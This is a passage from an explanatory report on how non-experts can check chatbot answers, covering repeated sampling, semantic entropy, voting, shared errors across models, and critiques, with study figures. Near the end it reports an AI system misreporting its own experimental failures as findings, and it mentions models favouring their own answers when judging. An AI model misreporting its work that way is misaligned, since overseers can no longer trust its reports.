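where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group *i*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value is a warning that the answer may be a confabulation.

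Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and simple maths. The average AUC was 0.79. A similar measure that used only the probabilities of particular wordings, regardless of meaning, scored 0.69. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people reading a model's explanations scored about 0.60. The comparison is rough because the questions and models were different, but repeated sampling seems to reveal more than careful reading does.

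Grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. In one test, a model gave the launch date of a television service once as 1998 and twice as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. A novice sorting answers by hand could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by treating paracetamol and acetaminophen as different drugs when they are the same one. Not knowing the subject therefore still matters a little, though the novice can ask a chatbot whether two answers mean the same thing.

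Longer replies need to be split into separate claims before they are compared, because two good biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues took GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, generated new answers to those questions, and measured how closely these agreed with the original claim. This picked out false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true. A novice could do the same with the few most important claims in a long reply.

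### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy is designed to detect arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it has learned a common misconception. A shared error is the same wrong answer given by several samples or several models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case of shared error within one model, where the default answer and 15 further samples all mean the same thing and are all wrong.

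In tests on four fairly small models, using science and trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors. An AUC below 0.5 means that the method tended to rate wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. This can happen because the repeated errors were chosen because they didn't vary, while some of the right answers did vary a little.

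This collapse is partly a matter of definition, since no measure of variation can detect an error that never varies. Tan and colleagues counted such errors in nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Errors that varied became much rarer as the models got larger, but repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Asking again would therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes.

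### Voting on hard science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. GPQA Diamond is a difficult test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, and the test's writers made the wrong ones plausible. For every question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single reply with that of a vote among 64.

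| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one reply | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the losses were typically smaller than the gains. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, a large vote will almost always select the wrong one, so accuracy falls by 10 points. If the right answer to another question appears 45% of the time and is clearly the most common, the vote will nearly always select it. Accuracy then rises by about 55 points, enough to offset five 10-point losses.

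The headline figures sound worse than they are, because a question counts as harmed even if its accuracy falls only from 5% to zero. Someone who asks many questions will care more about the average, but the average gain was modest and did not appear everywhere. Bahuguna formed hypotheses on 47 questions and tested them on another 151, where Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with or without the vote.

Ideally, a person would vote only on questions where voting helps. When Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question, accuracy rose 14 to 17 points above that of a single reply, though some of this came from fitting the choice to chance variation. A novice has no answer key, so Bahuguna tried using agreement among the replies instead. The procedure drew eight replies, accepted the most common answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64.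 It used roughly a third fewer samples than voting on every question but was no more accurate.

High agreement was also weak evidence that an answer was right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's 64 replies agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5% of the time, well above Qwen's average. Llama was right only 28.6% of the time at this level of agreement, slightly less often than when its replies were most divided. Bahuguna found no explanation for this and leaves it as an open problem.

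A single reply looks firm whether or not it matches the model's most common answer, so a person has to ask again to discover that the model often gives a different one. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen favoured the option letter it gave over the next most likely letter. Even in replies that contradicted Qwen's most common answer, the odds were typically more than 700 million to one, apparently because its earlier reasoning had already determined the letter.

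These results come from one unusually hard test of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its poor results are not very surprising. Neither model had been trained to reason at length before answering. Bahuguna tried to include three models that had, but one was unavailable and the other two produced so much text that a comparable test was unaffordable.

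### Models that reason before answering

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in size and training as well, so comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 models have a switch that changes only whether they reason. The paper tested them on five sets of maths, science and general-knowledge problems, with eight replies to each problem.

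To measure how often errors coincide, take all the wrong replies to one problem and draw two at random. The collision index is the probability that they give the same answer:

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where *n* is the number of wrong replies and nₐ the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. If six of eight replies are wrong, four of them give the same answer and the other two give different ones, the index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. An index near 1 means the wrong votes pile up on one answer, which makes it harder for the right answer to win.

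Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and on GPQA Diamond from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning models might get the easier problems right, leaving errors only on harder ones, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that both versions got wrong at least twice. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

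Reasoning also made errors much rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the models were right in fewer than half of their replies on 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. On these problems, the spread of wrong answers can decide the vote. Reasoning made the vote less dependable on them, but there were far fewer of them. When most replies were right, voting made the result wrong at most 0.2% of the time.

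The two effects roughly cancelled. On the 500 maths problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors found in single replies, whether the models reasoned or not. The reasoning version is still the better choice for a novice because it is right more often to begin with, but its remaining errors are more likely to look like a consensus.

Agreement was a fairly good guide to which answers to trust. With reasoning off, its AUC for the two Qwen3 models was about 0.95 on those maths problems and 0.87 to 0.89 on the other four sets together. With reasoning on, it was slightly lower, at 0.92 to 0.94 on the maths problems and 0.81 to 0.83 on the rest. These scores are far better than Bahuguna's results would suggest.

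Part of the difference comes from the question format. On a four-option test, a model that does not know the answer will still guess right a quarter of the time, and resampling cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. Althoubi gives the example of Google's Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it did not know, more than half of its right answers were lucky. Even a signal that perfectly identified when the model knew the answer could then not exceed an AUC of about 0.74, and agreement scored 0.61. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no list of options, so wrong guesses can vary more and agreement should be more informative.

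Althoubi tested whether giving more weight to replies that seemed more confident would improve on a plain count, using seven methods on eight models and five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations was reliably better. The weighted vote chose a different answer only 1.5% of the time, and in those cases it was right little more than half the time. A novice who can only count the answers therefore loses almost nothing without access to the model's internal probabilities.

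### Larger and newer models

The most extensive data on larger models come from Ding, who analysed 265,000 replies from three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Fifty-three students on a graduate computing course had collected the replies, writing their own prompts and drawing 50 replies per question. Ding also ran a small test on three Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.7, with ten replies to each of 48 GPQA questions.

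The table shows how well agreement works as a filter on GPQA Diamond questions. The filter accepts the most common answer if at least 75% of replies give it for the first two models, and at least 80% for the others. The last three columns are calculated from Bahuguna and Ding's figures.

| Model | Accuracy of the vote | Coverage | Precision | *t* | *f* | *t* ÷ *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31% | 18% | 29% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
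| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 30% | 53% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, answer only | 52% | 59% | 61% | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with working | 58% | 59% | 72% | 0.73 | 0.39 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4.1, answer only | 48% | 77% | 52% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 88% | 64% | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.29 |

GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than its cheaper mini version but gave the same answer more often when asked again, so the filter accepted 71% of its wrong answers. Asking the mini version to write out its working made the filter noticeably better. With Claude Opus 4.7, the filter accepted nearly everything, right or wrong. By these figures, it rejected only the six of 48 questions on which Opus's replies failed to reach 80% agreement, but the most common answer was wrong on five of those six.

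On these very hard questions, agreement was not a much better filter than reading. Unaided readers had ratios of *t* to *f* between 1.14 and 1.60 in the experiments with exam problems and medical questions, though the questions differ too much for a close comparison. Ding acknowledges that some of the repeated errors may be mistakes in the answer key, and the students did not record exactly which versions of GPT-4.1 they used. A smaller repeat with a known version also found GPT-4.1 more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

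Many of the errors persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every student who ran the question got a strong consensus for a wrong answer, even though they had written their prompts separately. Changing the order of the options made more difference. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across orders on only 56% of them, and the mini version's on 35%. Some of the apparent consensus was therefore a preference for certain positions in the list. For multiple-choice questions, it is better to reorder the options between attempts than to repeat the question word for word.

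*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) extended this work to two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using finance questions. The experimenters reworded each question, reordered or rewrote its options, added irrelevant details, and translated it into Spanish, French or German. The models were right about nine times in ten. But according to Bahuguna's summary of the results, 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across the variations, and in more than three quarters of those cases the models gave the same wrong answer to every version.

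Suppose a novice asks one of these models 100 such questions and accepts only answers that stay consistent. The model gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and about six of the wrong answers pass the check. Even if all 90 right answers pass, precision rises only from 90% to about 94%. The check would catch about four of the ten errors, which is useful for so little work, but the novice could not find the other six by asking the same model again. A different model might expose some of them if it does not make the same mistakes.

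## Comparing the answers of several models

Companies train their models on partly different data and in different ways, so one model may avoid a mistake that another makes every time. A user can therefore ask two or more models the same question, trust an answer they share and treat disagreement as a warning. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university about their use of chatbots. Twelve compared models with each other, including one who said, "I will open them all together and compare the results". Thirty-one checked answers outside AI.

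Some products make the comparison automatically. In Microsoft's Model Council mode, research agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models answer the same question. The user gets each agent's full report and a summary of where the reports agree and differ, so a novice doesn't have to compare two long reports on an unfamiliar subject.

In this check the models answer separately, whereas in a debate they read and criticise each other's replies. As with repeated samples, a person can use the answers as a filter or a vote, but a vote needs at least three models because two that disagree would tie.

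### A worked example with two models

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If wrong answers are also spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models pick the same wrong option on a third of that 9%, or 3% of all questions. They therefore agree on 52% of the questions and are right on 94% of those.

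Now suppose that both models are wrong on 18% of the questions and that, when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time, so both are right on 58% of the questions. They share a wrong answer on about 11%, so they agree on 69% of the questions, and when they agree, they are right 84% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
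| Both models right | 49% | 58% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 3% | 11% |
| Coverage (questions on which they agree) | 52% | 69% |
| Precision (agreed answers that are right) | 94% | 84% |
| Right answers accepted (*t*) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of either model where they disagree | 44% | 38% |

The two models with shared errors agree more often than the two independent models, but a larger share of the answers they agree on is wrong. A novice who sees only the answers would probably find the pair with shared errors more reassuring.

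How often both models are wrong depends on their error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, and on the correlation *ρ* between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two models always fail on the same questions:

both wrong = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy, and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best single model. If two models are each wrong 30% of the time and the correlation is 0.42, both are wrong on about 18% of questions (0.09 + 0.42 × 0.21), as in the example. At a correlation of 0.80, both are wrong on about 26%. If the first model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, a second model would get about 12 of those right, while another try with the same model would get only about 4 right. This is the main reason to ask a different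 model instead of repeating the question.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, the figure in the example. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

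More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies. On the four-option questions, the researchers' regression predicts that when two models of average accuracy both answer wrong, they will choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, it predicts about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the second set of questions, it added 7 points, and having the same underlying architecture added 8.

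Company names are also an imperfect guide to which models are alike. Text Unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A novice would have learned almost nothing from the two models' agreement.

Strong models may err alike because they make few careless mistakes, so most of their errors are on questions with a particularly tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in a test's answer key also make models look more alike than they are. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. For six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional. Across the whole test of more than 12,000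 questions, every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the difficult GPQA science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on 10 of 15 questions. GPT-4.1 shared a wrong answer with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, and with Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Chance would produce matches on 27% to 38% of these questions, given how often each model chose each option, so the result for Opus could be luck. The models also tended to repeat these wrong answers when asked again, so repeated sampling would not have exposed most of them.

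Agreement between models from different companies was still a better sign of a right answer than one model's agreement with itself. Ding's figures imply that 55% to 79% of the answers GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model were right, depending on the Claude model. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a question agreed, 52% of its answers were right. The comparison is rough because the 52% figure comes from a larger set of questions.

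Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the mistakes school pupils made in maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels human raters had settled on.

Choosing an accurate second model may matter more than choosing an unrelated one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how well 15 open models judged whether claims were true. They mostly compared verdicts extracted from the models' internal activity. With one extraction method, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower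 (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against 8.4%). Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

The value of agreement also depends on whether the models found something or found nothing. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched company filings for a certain kind of limit in loan agreements. When all four found one, other models that read the whole filing confirmed it in 138 of 140 cases. When all four found nothing, these other models found a limit in 16 of 220. In none of those 16 had the four systems overlooked a clause in the text they had. A novice can look for a rule that two chatbots both name, but when both find no rule, they may have missed the same document.

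### Votes among many models

Because models share errors, each extra model adds less to a vote. A standard formula converts *n* votes with an average correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent votes:

equivalent votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models judging other AI systems' work. At that correlation, ten votes are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more votes would never raise the total to five. At Chen's correlation of 0.42, the limit is between two and three. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

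Weak models can also outvote strong ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a vote among all 15 scored 0.843. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. That average may include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, so it is hard to compare with the 60% from Kim and colleagues.

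The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models. The models averaged 0.746, and a novice who chose one at random would score, on average, about ten points less than the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but that is true only for someone who already uses Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of the three next-best models, all of which beat the vote.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have reached that score. Chen points out that if all the models are wrong together on a share *β* of questions, no method that selects one of their answers can be right more than 1 − *β* of the time. Of 330 maths problems, 5.2% were answered wrongly by all 67 of Chen's models. The best single model scored 83.6%, so perfect selection could have added only about 11 percentage points.

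Multiple-choice tests make this ceiling look higher than it is, because in a large group some model will usually guess right. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions and found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers, all the models failed on the same 12.7%.

Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail. A small example shows why, and shows that they do not determine the result of a vote either. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions:

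| Question | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. But the majority is right on only one question in case 1 and on three in case 2. Someone who always knew which model to trust would get all four right in case 1 and three in case 2.

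Chen found that a vote among three models usually scored below the best of the three. Across all 455 groups of three that 15 models can form, the vote was on average 10 points worse on a hard set of questions and 2 points worse on an easier one. When the models were about equally accurate, one answer from each of three models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On the maths problems, the gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

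### Rescues and regressions

A single accuracy figure hides how many answers a check corrects and how many it spoils. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, counted these separately. A rescue turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression turns a right answer into a wrong one. The effect on accuracy is then

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / questions

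If a second model changes eight of 100 answers, correcting five wrong ones, making two correct ones wrong and replacing one wrong answer with another, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points.

Ma and Zhang gave 150 competition maths questions to three fairly small open reasoning models. Each model's starting answer was the most common of 16 replies. The researchers then collected eight further attempts, which were more replies from the same model, programs that the same model had written, or replies from one of the other two models. They changed the starting answer only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one, and they also tried thresholds of six, seven and eight.

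The starting vote was right 78.4% of the time on average. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 replies in only 43% of cases, with a margin of error from 32% to 56%. Even when the right answer was available, choosing it was unreliable. In a separate test, having a larger model choose among one model's five leading answers raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 1.1 on another.

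Further replies from the same model rarely changed the starting answer, altering 1% of answers at the threshold of five. When the starting answer was wrong, the further replies usually split between several answers (60% of cases) or repeated the mistake (31%).

At this threshold, replies from a more accurate model produced about nine rescues and fewer than one regression per 100 questions. Replies from a less accurate model produced slightly more regressions than rescues, though the difference could be due to chance. But someone with access to the more accurate model could use it alone. The table compares the options for all six pairs, again at the threshold of five. The combined figures are calculated from the differences Ma and Zhang report.

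| Starting model | Second model | Starting model alone | Combined | More accurate model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | R1-8B | 81.3% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | R1-8B | 84.2% | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

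Only one combination scored higher than its more accurate member, and its 1.8-point gain was within the margin of error. Eight replies from Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.0%. Stricter thresholds did not produce a clear gain for any pair either. They prevented some regressions but also most of the rescues. When all eight replies had to agree, more accurate second models changed the answer on only five different questions.

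These results concern replacing one answer with another, and do not settle whether agreement is a good filter. The tests also cover only contest maths and three models well behind the best now available.

### Running a program as a check

For questions with a computable answer, a model can write a program for a computer to run. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, requiring at least five of the eight programs to agree produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 questions. Requiring at least six to agree produced 2.6 rescues and no regressions. Programs also repeated fewer mistakes. When the starting answer was wrong, at least five programs gave the same wrong answer in 11% of cases, compared with 31% for further written replies.

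Running the programs, not just writing them, seems to matter. In a separate test, Ma and Zhang compared running gpt-oss-20b's programs with asking the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never changed an answer. The evidence is thin because the changed answers came from only five questions.

A person who can't program can still use this check by asking a chatbot to write and run the code, if the product allows it. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by both. A short program can test each number and print the correct answer, 400. But if the program leaves out the "but not by both" condition, it will still run without errors and print 466. As Ma and Zhang point out, a successful run does not show that the program solves the original problem. A novice should therefore ask for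 a plain description of what the program counts and compare it with the question.

Many programs also produced nothing usable. On 29% of the questions where the starting answer was wrong, fewer than five of the eight programs gave a usable result. The method works only when the answer follows from information the user already has, so a program can work out the repayments on a loan but not whether two medicines interact.

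### When the models disagree

A novice who wants to rely on the stronger model first has to identify it. Public test results are a reasonable guide. In the Colombian law test, the models ranked in much the same order across areas of law, and their ranking on multiple-choice questions closely matched their ranking on written answers. Price is less reliable, since GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than its cheaper mini version in Ding's tests. A small private trial may also mislead. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the weaker model will score higher on a 20-question quiz nearly one time in five.

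Predicting which model will be right about a particular question is much harder. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing among 15 models for each question. The best captured only 9% of the possible gain, which could be chance, and two did worse than always using the strongest model. In one method, GPT-5-mini read a description of each model's strengths and chose the strongest model every time. These methods used only the question, while a novice can also read the competing answers, but people who rely on reading alone judge them poorly.

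A novice who always sides with the stronger of two models does no better than one who uses that model alone. Comparing the models is more useful for deciding what to look up. In the example with shared errors, the models disagree on 31 of 100 questions, which include 19 of the first model's 30 errors. A novice who looked up those 31 and found the right answer each time would raise accuracy from 70% to 89%. Looking up 31 questions at random would raise it only to 79%. Neither model is right on nearly a quarter of the disputed questions, so the novice should not assume that one of the two answers is correct.

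Asking about the opposite of a claim can expose some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues asked models, in separate questions, whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one, which a person can see without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found the test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The test cannot expose an error when the models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

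People may put too much weight on agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed an AI system's advice more often when its component predictions agreed, even though the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% in both cases. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice on predictions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The advice came from simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

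People made more accurate predictions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding when to follow the advice. Extra models also add few independent votes, so a novice probably has little to gain from consulting more than three.

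## Having models criticise each other's answers

When two models disagree, a novice learns that at least one is wrong, but not which one or why. A critique, a model's written account of what is wrong with an answer, might supply the reason. If a chatbot names Jupiter as the planet with the most moons, a second model might object that the count is out of date. A novice would probably not have thought of that objection but can check it in a minute.

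Much of the research on critiques belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Researchers have tried four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the novice receives | What the novice still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews its own answer | Comments and perhaps a new answer | Whether to keep the old answer or take the new one |
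| A second model reviews the answer | A list of alleged faults | Which faults are real and which of them matter |
| Two models argue for opposite answers | Two cases, each attacking the other | Which case has better evidence |
| Several models revise after reading each other | A final answer or a count of votes | Whether the models agreed for good reasons |

### Finding a flaw and checking one

Critiques could help people without expertise because checking a flaw that somebody has pointed out is often easier than finding it. Some toy tasks in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) show this. In one, a model alphabetised a long list of words, and a critique identified two neighbouring words that were in the wrong order. A reader looking for the mistake may have to go through the whole list, but a reader checking the critique needs to compare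 only two words. In another, the answer given for 505,579 + 900,050 was 1,505,629, and the critique was that the second digit should be a 4, which a reader can confirm by adding 5 and 9.

Some critiques are no easier to check than the original answer. If the critique is that a medication schedule puts two tablets too close together, someone with no medical training cannot tell whether it is right. But they now have a narrow question to look up or ask a pharmacist.

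Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques on people looking for faults in short summaries of stories and articles. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Some of the summaries were written by a model and others by people, some of whom had deliberately planted a hard-to-spot flaw. Half of the reviewers worked alone, and the others saw eight model-written critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore.

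Reviewers given the critiques found about 50% more faults than reviewers working alone. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27%, and found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54%. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms of their summaries valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. Because the assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms overall, they also wrote more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2.

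The reviewers had the original passage and needed no special training to understand it. The critiques mainly showed them where to look, rather than supplying knowledge they lacked. Even so, the reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

If a model criticises an answer and finds nothing wrong, that is only limited reassurance that the answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could write a critique identifying the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities shrank as models grew. They concluded that models probably had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques.

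### A model reviews its own answer

The easiest way to get a critique is to ask a chatbot to check its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. They ran up to two rounds of review and gave the model no outside information.

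| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama-2-70B, grade-school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Accuracy fell in every row. The GPT-4 maths test had 200 questions, so two rounds of review changed 13 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on the commonsense questions. Huang and colleagues think this is because the wrong options often sounded relevant, and asking for a review nudged the model towards picking a different option.

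Earlier research had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains arose because the experimenters had used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With the key, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%, because the model could no longer change a correct answer to a wrong one. A novice has no answer key to prevent such changes.

Some apparent gains also came from an incomplete first question. In one earlier experiment, the model did a writing task with set requirements, but the prompt gave them in full only when asking for the review. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements in the first request, the model's first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. Someone who forgot to mention a requirement will therefore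 usually get a better answer by starting again with a complete question.

The wording of the review request also matters. When the researchers asked Llama-2 to report any serious problems in its maths answers, one review reduced its accuracy from 62.0% to 43.5%. When they asked it to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why, accuracy fell only to 58.0%. If a model changes its answer after a leading question such as "What did you get wrong?", the change is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was bad. Asking the original question again in a new conversation is a better test, because it doesn't suggest that there was a mistake.

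Self-correction has a better record when the model receives new information, according to the review of earlier work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). For example, a novice can run a program and paste in its error message without understanding either.

All the models Huang and colleagues tested are now old, so the size of the losses may not apply to current ones. But recent models still overlook some of their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader with no training in AI research might still have asked why more than a fifth of the answers were blank.

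A model may also favour its own answer when judging it against another, a bias called self-preference. This would do most harm when the model's own answer is poor, and even the strongest models can fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. It is therefore safer to have a third model choose between two models' answers, since it has no answer of its own to favour.

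### A second model reviews the answer

A separate critic has no earlier answer to defend. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer programs. It quoted the code it criticised and explained what was wrong, so the reader knew where to look.

To create programs with known mistakes, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written. The contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, reviewed the same code without AI help. They spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals.

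CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, and so did an ordinary version of ChatGPT told to look for problems. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, but also noticed that some reviewers lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular software library worked. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

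CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than the human reviewers did. The researchers could adjust how many problems it listed. Longer lists caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms, and even after training the rate of false alarms was "still quite high". When contractors worked from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. But these contractors were experienced programmers, and a novice would probably find it harder to decide which comments to delete.

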